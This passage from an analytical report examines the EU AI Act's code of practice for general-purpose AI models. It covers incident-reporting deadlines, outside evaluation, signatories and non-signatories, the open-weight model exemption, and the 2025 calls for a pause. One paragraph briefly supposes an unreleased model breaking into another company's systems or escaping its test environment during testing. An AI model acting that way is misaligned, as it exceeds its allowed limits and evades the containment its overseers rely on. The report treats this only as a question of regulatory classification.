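The security rules protect the model's parameters from theft. At a minimum, the company must defend against insiders and against a well-equipped criminal group, which the chapter defines as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The chapter does not name foreign intelligence services, though a company must also consider any other attackers it expects. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

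By the day of release, the company must send the AI Office a model report. The report contains the reasons for accepting the risks, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, the test results and at least five random samples of the model's output from each relevant test. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it files an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions. The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

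Finally, the company has to report serious incidents. The time limit starts on the day it learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
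| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

These deadlines partly settle how the Act treats an unreleased model that misbehaves in a test. The chapter covers a model's whole life, so a model that broke into another company's systems during testing would seem to come under the five-day rule. An escape from the test environment that harmed nobody would be a "near miss", which has no deadline. A near miss may oblige the company to revise its framework or update a model report, and the AI Office might hear of it only then. The five-day rule may not apply even to the break-in, because the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems rather than models and takes precedence over the code.

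### What changed between the first draft and the last

The first draft had 22 measures, and the drafters planned to attach performance indicators to them so that companies would know exactly how to show compliance. The final text has no such indicators.

Measure 17 of the first draft covered outside evaluation, under the heading "Independent expert systemic risk and mitigation assessments". The final text requires a company to have qualified outsiders test its model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one that counts as safe. A company may use any of its models released before July 2025 as the comparison, even one that never went through the full assessment, as long as the company has no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. This exception is useful for smaller models but rarely for a new flagship, which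 normally outscores its predecessors.

The other exception applies when the company looks for an evaluator and finds nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days counts as a search. The company must then treat the lack of an outside opinion as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether to release.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for what they find, and it normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days.

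Industry groups, including CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, objected to compulsory outside assessment during the drafting. Their legal argument was fair, since Article 55 does not mention outside testers and recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", which suggests that a company could choose. But a code that only repeated the Act would have given companies no new guidance, and letting companies test their own models creates an obvious risk of a conflict of interest. The final code kept the requirement, with its exceptions. For firms that sign, it therefore restores part of what negotiators left out of the Act in December 2023, when they dropped Spain's proposal for approved outside testers. This is the best evidence against the forecast that companies would strip the code of its substance.

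The list of risks changed more in the companies' favour. The first draft named six, and the final text kept four of them. Automated AI research became part of the loss-of-control risk, and large-scale discrimination moved to the longer list of examples.

The third draft, from March 2025, had gone further and made that longer list optional. A group of MEPs who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They said that using a code to narrow a law that Parliament and governments had agreed on was dangerous and undemocratic. The final text requires companies to draw on the examples when they compile their own list of risks, so the protest probably had some effect.

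The effect is smaller than it looks because a risk on the company's list must still meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Discrimination often won't, because it is not specific to the most advanced models, as Hacker and colleagues had pointed out. A company can therefore complete every step and still conclude that this chapter does not require it to address discrimination.

Lobbying does not fully explain this change. The chairs regarded risks specific to frontier capabilities as the core of the Act's definition, and on that reading discrimination never fit well. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they attributed their revisions to feedback from stakeholders in general, gathered through a survey, provider workshops and other meetings. The drafts alone do not show whose comments led to which change.

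Whistleblower protection was weakened the most between the first draft and the final code. The first draft gave it a measure of its own, Measure 19. In the final text, not retaliating against staff who report systemic risks is one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture, along with anonymous staff surveys and clear messages from management. Companies must promote such a culture, but the examples are only indications of one. EU whistleblower law still applies, but in their statement the chairs listed whistleblower protection among the remaining legal gaps and asked the AI Office to open its own channel for disclosures. They also referred to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", so the cut may reflect doubts about how far a code could go as well as pressure from companies.

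The forecast of a watered-down code was therefore right about several provisions and wrong about the most expensive one. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported complaints from industry and civil society. Virkkunen's statement welcoming the code gave little support to the claim that it was independent of the companies: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs."

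### The American objections

The US government opposed the code while the drafters were still revising it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance criticised Europe for regulating AI too heavily and said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission arguing against adopting the code in its draft form. Press reports linked the letter to a complaint, shared by American companies, that the code created burdens beyond those in the Act.

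Most companies in the upper tier are American, so the complaint was to be expected. The letter did not stop the code, and the final text kept outside evaluation and the copyright chapter, the parts that companies had attacked most. The Commission may have softened other provisions because of the letter, but nothing on the public record shows this. The largest American developers, apart from Meta, still signed the code.

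### Who signed, and why some did not

Company statements in early 2025 made a wider refusal look likely. In February, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign the draft as it stood and called some of its requirements unworkable. Kent Walker, his counterpart at Google, said the draft was a step in the wrong direction.

Walker changed his mind and announced on 30 July that Google would sign, because the final code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had. He still worried that the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe, citing departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Google's case shows how the two forecasts interacted. Its public criticism was part of a negotiation, and the company was willing to sign once the text had moved some way towards its position.

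About 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had both fought the model rules in 2023 but signed the whole code. Anthropic also signed, saying the code advanced principles of transparency, safety and accountability that it had long supported.

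Meta refused to sign. On 18 July Kaplan wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that the code would hold back the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

Kaplan's claim about scope has some basis, as outside evaluation shows, but his claim about uncertainty is weaker. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes, from the code's own text, that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing does not give a company complete legal protection. But a company that does not sign has to satisfy the same vague articles with less guidance on what the AI Office will accept. Meta may have valued its freedom to argue over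 the meaning of the Act more than that guidance. This would be a reasonable choice for a company with a large legal department, though Kaplan did not put it that way.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission had already confirmed that companies could choose among the chapters, according to MLex's *AI model providers told they can opt out from parts of EU code of practice*. In its announcement, xAI supported the code's safety provisions but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". This was unexpected, because most of the public argument since 2023 had been about whether the duties for the most capable models were too heavy. xAI accepted the chapter that sets out those duties and rejected the documentation and copyright rules, which also apply to far smaller companies.

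Other large developers are missing from the Commission's list of signatories. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies that have not signed. ByteDance and Tencent are not on the list either, and neither are Apple and Nvidia, which also train their own models. These companies have not necessarily refused to sign. They may think they have no model on the EU market that the code would cover, or they may be complying without signing. Either way, the AI Office has no commitment from them beyond what the law requires.

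The prediction that firms would refuse to sign the code came true for one of the largest American developers and, less visibly, for the Chinese ones. Bommasani and colleagues had named Google, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and ByteDance among the developers of models above the threshold in August 2024, and three of those five signed.

### Why the list became shorter

An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 28 names as well as xAI in its list of signatories. By 1 August 2026 the list had 21 names, and it had the same 21 in September. Someone who compared only the totals might conclude that companies were leaving as enforcement approached.

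The names suggest a less dramatic change, since none of the eight signatories that disappeared is a known developer of large models and every major signatory stayed. The eight were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One signatory, AI Studio Delta, joined. The European Commission (2025) had listed at least two of the eight, Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions, since August 2025, when any provider "or potential future provider" could sign by sending in a form.

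The page gives no reason for the change. Signatories can withdraw at any time, so the eight may have left by choice, perhaps once they saw that the duties did not apply to them. Or the Commission may have removed signatories that did not provide general-purpose models. Either explanation would fit a list that had few checks at first and was treated more seriously as the enforcement date approached. The code probably covers as many frontier models as it did before.

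The original total of 26 therefore overstated the code's success a little. A better measure is how many companies with upper-tier models have signed the safety chapter. By that measure, the code did well among American and European developers, with Meta as the main exception, and badly among Chinese ones.

### What refusing changes in law

Refusing to sign the code changes only how a company has to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the code. Other companies must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain why these are sufficient, for example with a "gap analysis", a point-by-point comparison with the code. The code therefore remains the standard even for companies that reject it. Meta, which refused to sign, has not promised to follow each measure, but it can expect questions about the ones it leaves out.

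A company that signs only some of the chapters loses the benefit for the rest. xAI has to show by other means that it meets the documentation and copyright duties. Signing can also affect fines, because Article 101 allows the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets them.

Neither company has to publish its explanation, which goes to the AI Office, so the public documents give only a partial account. The first version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, overlapped with the code on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but it did not treat loss of control or manipulation as risks that needed their own limits. Meta wrote it before the duties began, partly to meet a voluntary promise from an international summit in Seoul, so it is evidence of what the company was already doing but weak evidence of the Act's effect.

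xAI published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025, weeks after it signed, which covers malicious use and loss of control. That document belongs to the chapter xAI accepted. It does not answer the harder question of how the company meets the copyright and documentation duties without the code.

In 2026 the European Commission listed Meta among the signatories of a different EU code, which covers the marking of AI-generated content and supports another part of the Act. Meta evidently objected in 2025 to the terms of the code for general-purpose models, not to signing codes in general.

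### How well signatories keep the code

The public evidence on this comes mostly from the companies and the Commission. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. Because this is OpenAI's own account, it shows that the company takes the code seriously enough to measure itself against it, but not whether it did so fairly.

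Some overlap between the companies' practices and the code was to be expected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks with levels of dangerous capability before the first draft of the code existed, and the safety chapter turns that practice into a commitment. If a comparison finds the companies largely in line with the code, the reason may be that the code was based on what they already did. The provisions to watch are those that went beyond common practice in 2025, such as free access for outside evaluators to model versions with few safeguards, and model reports every six months.

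Outsiders can check these only in part. The full frameworks and model reports go to the AI Office, and a company may cut from the public summary anything that is commercially sensitive or would weaken its safeguards. The Commission also said that, for the first months, it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A document missing in late 2025 therefore did not necessarily mean that a company had broken its commitments.

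The signatories meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The taskforce is meant to make companies apply the code consistently, and it does not grade them.

The AI Office can learn far more than the public can. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* found them less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. By late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole code, about safety incidents.

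## Open models: the warnings of 2022 and 2023, tested from August 2025

Several developers that did not sign the code, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, let anyone download some of their models. These models are called open-weight because the developer publishes their trained parameters, or weights. They are not always open source, since a licence can restrict their use. Meta called its July 2023 release of Llama 2 "open innovation", but *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from OpenUK, a British open-technology group that supported the launch, says the model was never open source. The difference matters legally because the Act's exemption for open models depends on the licence.

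When Llama 2 was released, open-source developers had been warning for almost a year that the Act would discourage anyone without a legal department from publishing a model.

### The duties that open developers said they could not meet

Alex Engler, who had forecast the Act's worldwide effect two months earlier, criticised a Council draft in August 2022 in Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022). The draft would have required developers of general-purpose AI to manage risks, govern their data, document their models and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, even if they gave the models away. Developers could avoid these requirements by banning misuse and successfully preventing it. Engler called that "completely impossible" for open developers, who cannot monitor a model once other people have downloaded it.

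He expected legal risk because national regulators might read the Act in different ways, and because a company whose product caused a disaster might try to shift the blame by suing the developers of the open model inside it. He thought people would then stop releasing models, which would give large companies more control over the technology and deprive researchers of the models they use to study bias and reliability. He cited Bloom, a language model built by more than 900 researchers, which was exposed to EU law because they had trained it on a French government supercomputer. He wanted the EU to regulate open models only once someone used them for something risky, as the Commission's 2021 draft had done.

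The Parliament's 2023 text raised the same problem in a different form, by excluding foundation models from its exemption for most open-source AI components. GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and three other organisations replied in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which Akin Gump's *Technology Organizations Address Open-Source Development in EU AI Act* (2023) dates to 26 July. They supported documentation duties, because any successful open project has to document its work for new contributors. They thought the biggest obstacle was the requirement for a quality management system. Such a system normally assumes a finished product, which sets the standard to meet, and staff who know both the law and the technology, but a volunteer project usually has neither.

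They considered three more duties impractical. Hiring independent auditors is expensive. Volunteers usually train on someone else's computers, so they can't measure the energy use. And it was unclear who would keep a model's documentation for ten years, since EleutherAI, one of the six, was an informal volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, circulated its own amendments in *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*. It argued that independent developers "cannot feasibly comply" with most of the article on foundation models. It called more duties unworkable than the other groups did, including registering the model, writing extensive technical documentation and publishing a summary of copyrighted training data. Developers who adapt someone else's model might never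 have seen its original data. Stability AI wanted the article to cover only models intended for high-risk systems, close to the position France, Germany and Italy took that November.

Much stronger claims had already spread in May 2023, two days after two parliamentary committees approved the text. *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023), a post that readers copied onto at least one web forum, claimed that the Act would ban companies such as OpenAI, Amazon, Google and IBM from offering access to generative models through their online interfaces. It also claimed that developers would need an expensive licence before releasing a model in Europe, that GitHub would be liable for hosting unlicensed models, and that the fine would be €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

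The writer was right that foundation models fell outside the open-source exemption. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), published on the day of the committee vote, raised the same concern in its title while welcoming the text overall. Most of the post's other claims were wrong. The Parliament's text required developers to register models, not obtain licences, and its maximum fine for foundation model providers was half the amount in the post. *For those of you who are all “just the facts”*, a rebuttal from the time, pointed out that the rules protecting hosting services from liability would not change.

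*Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?* (Morrison, July 2023) quoted an AI expert who considered open release incompatible with safe deployment because nobody can easily take responsibility for misuse. Engler had started from the same fact and concluded that the law should not hold the developer responsible for misuse.

The final Act dropped or narrowed most of the duties these groups had objected to, at least for open models below the 10^25 threshold.

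| Duty in the warnings | Who objected | Open model below 10^25 in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse after release | Engler | No such duty |
| Run a quality management system | GitHub, Hugging Face and others; Stability AI | No such duty |
| Involve independent experts | GitHub, Hugging Face and others; Stability AI | No such duty |
| Measure energy and computing use | GitHub, Hugging Face and others | Exempt, as part of the technical documentation |
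| Keep documentation for ten years | GitHub, Hugging Face and others; Stability AI | No such duty |
| Publish a summary of training data | Stability AI | Still required, and for all content, not only copyrighted works |
| Obtain a licence before release | The writer of the May 2023 post | No such duty |

The July 2023 paper came closest to the eventual law. It proposed basic duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for models that were commercially deployed or exceeded some threshold that the AI Office would review. The warnings therefore concerned drafts that never became law, and releases since August 2025 can only test the milder final version.

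### What the exemption covers

Open developers are exempt from the two documentation duties, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Published weights show how a model works but reveal little to authors about the texts and images used to train it.

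The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, lists terms that disqualify a licence, such as "research only", "non-commercial" and a fee for companies above a certain number of users. Narrow safety restrictions are acceptable.

A model loses the exemption if users must pay to get or use it, must buy support with it, can get it only from a platform that charges a fee or shows advertising, or must hand over personal data for reasons other than security. Optional paid extras are allowed, so a company could publish a model's weights and sell support, or a more advanced model, to anyone who wants it.

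Stability AI's own models would probably fail this test. Since July 2024 its standard licence has been free for small users, but companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue have to pay. Below the threshold, losing the exemption only adds a duty to prepare two sets of documentation and, for a developer outside the EU, to appoint a representative.

Open models with systemic risk get no exemption. The European Commission's *Recital 104* gives the lawmakers' view that an open licence and a transparent model are not sufficient reason to excuse a provider. It makes sense to still require testing, since publishing a model does not show whether it can help with a cyberattack. Harm from an open model is also harder to undo. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that people can run published weights without the developer's guardrails.

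Engler's objection still applies to these models. Article 55 requires a provider to reduce risks from a model's use and to track serious incidents. An open developer can test a model before release, but it cannot correct or withdraw downloaded copies, and it will hear of an incident only if someone reports it. It therefore has to do most of this work before publication. For a sufficiently dangerous model, the only adequate measure might be to withhold the weights.

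### Four models under the rules

**A small research model.** A university that trains a model with one billion parameters on 500 billion tokens uses about 3 × 10^21 operations. That is far below 10^23, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose, so the university probably has no obligations under these articles. A model with seven billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would be about at that level.

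The larger model could still be exempt. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, explains that the Act does not cover models developed solely for scientific research. The Act also covers only models that someone supplies in the course of a commercial activity, and under EU guidance on product law, occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial. It is unclear whether a university that publishes models regularly and works with companies would be exempt. If the university counted as a provider, it would have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

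A Canadian start-up trains a model with 12 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^24 operations, and publishes it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The start-up must produce the same two documents and respect authors' reservations of rights when it collects data, but it does not have to test the model for dangerous abilities. Under a non-commercial licence, it would also have to write the documentation and appoint a representative.

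**An open model above 10^25.** If the same company uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train its model, it must notify the Commission whatever the licence, probably before training ends. It must then meet every duty in both tiers unless it can show that the model poses no systemic risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest real example, although its licence would not have qualified anyway, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. In August 2025 the Hugging Face guide listed no existing model that was both in the upper tier and under a free licence.

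Mistral Large 3 may have been the first. Mistral released it under the Apache 2.0 licence in December 2025. It has 675 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for each token, so its main training run would pass 10^25 floating-point operations after about 41 trillion tokens. Mistral has not said how many tokens it trained on, so outsiders cannot tell which duties apply.

A German firm fine-tunes the Canadian model on its own documents, using 5 × 10^22 operations. That is 5% of the original training compute, well under the one-third at which the firm would become a provider, so it has no obligations as a model provider. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the limit is instead a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The firm exceeds that limit and so becomes a provider.

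The open-source exemption makes this more likely, because an exempt developer does not have to write the documentation that would contain the figure. But the firm can usually estimate the figure from the number of parameters and tokens. If the firm did become a provider, it would have to document only its own changes and new data. This answers Stability AI's objection that people who adapt models can't account for data they never saw.

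### Licences that leave out Europe

Meta and Tencent have both published models with licences that exclude people in the EU. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next Llama models, which could process images as well as text, in Europe because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied individuals living in the EU and companies based there the rights to its multimodal models. The same restriction applied to the whole Llama 4 family in April 2025 because every Llama 4 model handles images.

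The AI Act does not seem to have been the main reason Meta withheld its multimodal models from the EU. Meta still released text-only models there, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was large enough for the Act's upper tier. The Act's duties for model providers do not distinguish between text and images, so a company trying to avoid them would have had more reason to withhold the 405B model than a small multimodal one. Data protection is a better explanation, because Meta trains on material from its social networks, and photographs of people raise harder questions than text. Meta did release the multimodal models in the UK, which has similar data protection law, but regulators there may have given it clearer answers.

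The licence would also be a poor way to avoid the Act. It lets people in the EU use products that contain the models, so an American company can sell Europeans an app built on Llama 4, though a French company may not build one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer whose model reaches the EU inside another firm's product generally still counts as the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly excluded that use.

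Tencent's licences go further than Meta's. Those for several Hunyuan models, including HunyuanVideo (December 2024) and Hunyuan-A13B (June 2025), do not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and forbid using the models or their output there. These terms look more like an attempt to stay outside European law than Meta's do. But the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act can't explain the whole list. Tencent may have left out places where it expected legal costs and few customers.

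The best evidence on causes comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. For Meta, the figures were about 26% and 15%. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mainly data protection, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

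The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Figueiredo (2026) reported in MLex that the researchers warned enforcement could still create barriers, because the study ended before the Commission's powers began. The study is also limited as evidence about open models, because it leaves out Mistral and the Chinese developers, relies on public statements about motives, and mostly covers models that are not open. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, noted that the EU is reviewing the Act's copyright provisions. Stricter provisions would directly affect open developers, because the copyright policy is one of the two duties they still have.

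### What developers released after August 2025

Developers kept releasing open models after the duties began. The table lists a selection from the first five months, with one release from each of ten developers.

| Month | Release | Developer's base | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | United States | Apache 2.0 |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | MIT |
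| September 2025 | Apertus, from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | Switzerland | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-Next | China | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-4.6 | China | MIT |
| October 2025 | IBM's Granite 4.0 | United States | Apache 2.0 |
| October 2025 | MiniMax-M2 | China | MIT |
| November 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Modified MIT |
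| November 2025 | Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 | United States | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | France | Apache 2.0 |

None of these licences excludes Europe. MIT is another standard open-source licence, and Moonshot's modification only requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. OpenAI, one of the companies the May 2023 post predicted the EU would shut out, released an open model three days after the duties began. It was the first language model whose weights OpenAI had published since GPT-2 in 2019.

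Companies kept releasing open models in 2026. OpenUK describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, as close to the best proprietary models, and lists Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, among that month's other releases. GovAI found no model publicly released by its four companies in the first five months of the year that was late to reach the EU or unavailable there.

This is strong evidence against the claim that the Act would shut American open-source software out of Europe, and fairly strong evidence against a general collapse in open releases. It is weaker evidence that open developers can operate under the rules, because many may not be following them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, published on 7 August 2026 by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, reports a search for the training summaries that even open developers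 must publish. The lab found one for MiniMax but for no other Chinese developer, though DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others had also released models.

The lab may have missed some summaries, since it said even Google's and Anthropic's were hard to find, and a model already on the market before August 2025 does not need one until 2027. But the pattern among Chinese developers is too consistent for these reasons to explain it fully. That month, the AI Office's first formal requests covered training summaries, among other subjects.

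Apertus is a better test of whether a non-commercial project can comply. Its developers published a training summary for the Act alongside the model. But they had public funding and a national supercomputer, so their experience is weak evidence that informal volunteer groups, the main concern of the July 2023 paper, could comply too.

### The conditional forecast

Forecasters had a chance to estimate the size of the chilling effect. In October 2023, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* whether an open model would be among the most capable at the start of several future years. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025. Metaculus annulled the part about 2026, and the part about 2028 is still open.

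A conditional question on Metaculus linked the 2028 part to whether the EU would regulate foundation models. RyanBeck and colleagues had posted the regulation question on the same day, and it resolved as "yes" in July 2024. The only recorded community forecast for the conditional question is 50%, with no label showing whether it assumes regulation or no regulation. Forecasters who expected the Act to suppress open models would have given a lower probability with regulation than without it, so we can't tell from one figure whether they expected any effect. A forecast of exactly 50% may also mean that few people made one.

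### Evidence that a count of releases would miss

A count cannot include models that nobody published. One way to look for such models is to check whether developers stop just short of the threshold. *If CA 1047 passes, will we see a cluster of open-source models*, a prediction-market question about a Californian bill, asked whether there would be more open models just under the bill's cut-off than above it. The EU equivalent would be a group of open models at 8 or 9 × 10^24 operations that was not there before the Act.

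The public figures do not show such a group. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's R1 each used only about a third of the threshold in their main training runs, and both were released before the duties began. Chinese developers also have limited access to advanced chips, which is reason enough to train efficiently. The test will become harder to apply as reinforcement learning takes up more of the total training compute, because developers rarely publish how much they use for it.

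A second sign would be a difference between large and small developers. The table above lists almost only companies and well-funded institutes. If volunteer groups and European universities published fewer models after 2025 while companies published more, the total could rise even though the July 2023 warning had come true for the people it was about. CEPS said in June 2026 that European companies, public agencies and researchers depend on open models that come mostly from American and Chinese developers. That was already largely true before the Act, and training costs are an obvious alternative explanation, so the useful comparison is with similar groups in countries without such a law. Interviews with developers who abandoned a release, or whose lawyers advised against one, would give more direct evidence, as long as the researchers also asked about data protection and copyright.

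Licence files are worth watching too, because a developer that has ignored the training summary can respond to a request from the AI Office by publishing one or by adding an exclusion like Tencent's to its next model's licence. Such an exclusion would not change the number of releases worldwide, and only Europeans would lose the right to use the model.

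## 2025 to July 2026: from calls for a pause to the Digital Omnibus

Developers released those open models under duties that many companies and several governments had tried to postpone. The duties for general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2025, and most of the high-risk rules a year later. In June and July 2025 ministers, executives and lobbyists asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act. Some wanted to pause only the high-risk rules, while others wanted to pause the model rules too, and this difference matters a great deal for judging who was right.

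### Who wanted a pause, and of what

Poland, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2025, raised the idea of a pause when telecommunications ministers met in early June. The Czech government wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The idea was also gaining support in Germany, according to Stieffatre's *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*. Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, was more cautious. She said that if the standards were not ready in time, "we must not rule out postponing certain parts" of the Act.

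She meant the European technical standards, which were running late. Without them, a company selling a hiring tool would have to guess what level of accuracy or human oversight a regulator would accept.

Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, gave the same reason, telling his parliament that the Act was confusing because it would come into force "without there being common standards", as Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* reported. Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025) called him the first head of government to ask for a pause. He took the request to the other EU leaders in late June and seems to have wanted the whole Act paused.

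Business groups were more explicit about the model rules. CCIA Europe, the trade association that had objected to outside testing in the code of practice, asked EU leaders for a pause. Its senior vice-president, Daniel Friedlaender, said that weeks before the rules began, critical parts of the Act were missing, and that the EU would "risk stalling innovation altogether", according to InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*. A group of start-ups and investors, including the AI companies Synthesia and Lovable, published a letter that called for a "well-calibrated pause" and warned that start-ups could leave Europe, Sifted reported. Johannes Schildt, the founder of a Swedish health company, had begun drafting the letter after Kristersson spoke out.

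The best-known request came on 3 July 2025, when the heads of large European companies wrote to Ursula von der Leyen and three other members of the Commission. They asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before the main obligations began. According to the passage quoted by Out-Law News, the pause was to cover high-risk systems, whose rules were due in August 2026, and general-purpose models, whose rules were due in August 2025 "while the corresponding and much anticipated code of practice has yet to be ...".

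The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counted 46 executives, while RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed 50 organisations. Only a few signatories, such as Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, build models that the Act's chapter on general-purpose models might cover. Most use AI or put it into products, including Airbus, Lufthansa, BNP Paribas, the puzzle maker Ravensburger and the sugar producer Südzucker. The German AI Association and the European AI Forum, which had taken part in the 2023 dispute over foundation models, also signed.

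In the United States, the clearest call for a delay came from business. In a US Chamber of Commerce statement on 6 June, Helzer and Torres (2025) wrote that the Chamber "strongly supports" the Polish proposal, because the Act's language was too broad and its obligations unclear. The Chamber is a lobby group, so its statement is not evidence of what the Trump administration wanted. The administration's public complaints, including Vance's speech in Paris and the April letter about the code, were mainly about how much the rules required, not when they would begin.

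Civil-society groups wanted no delay. On 9 July, EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, published the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), in which 52 organisations, experts and academics opposed any attempt to postpone the Act or reopen its text. They feared that the Commission's "simplification" agenda would become a way to weaken protections across EU law, including those for the environment and democracy. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying in Brussels, made a similar complaint in a press release quoted by IAPP. These warnings came without probabilities, but they imply a prediction that once lawmakers reopened the Act to move a date, they would also cut its content.

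Joe Duball, a news editor at IAPP, came closest to an ordinary forecast when he wrote in *Navigate 2025* that the EU looked "more and more likely" to stop the clock on the Act. He gave no date and, at least in that sentence, didn't say which parts he meant.

### The Commission's assurance

On 4 July, the day after the executives' letter, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "there is no stop the clock", and that there would be no grace period or pause. IAPP reported that he was referring to the deadlines in the law.

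For the model duties, this was already close to settled, because the Commission can't move a starting date by itself and 2 August was four weeks away. When it did propose a delay later that year, the Parliament and the Council took eight months to turn it into law. The Commission could have decided not to enforce the duties for a while, but the Act already gave providers a year without fines.

For the high-risk rules, which were still 13 months away, the assurance was a real commitment, but other statements from the Commission were less firm. A different spokesperson said all options remained open in the planned package of changes to digital law. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* described the Commission as refusing a general grace period "at this stage". Virkkunen had said she would decide by the end of August whether to recommend a pause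 if standards and guidelines were not ready.

The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August.

### From the proposal to the law

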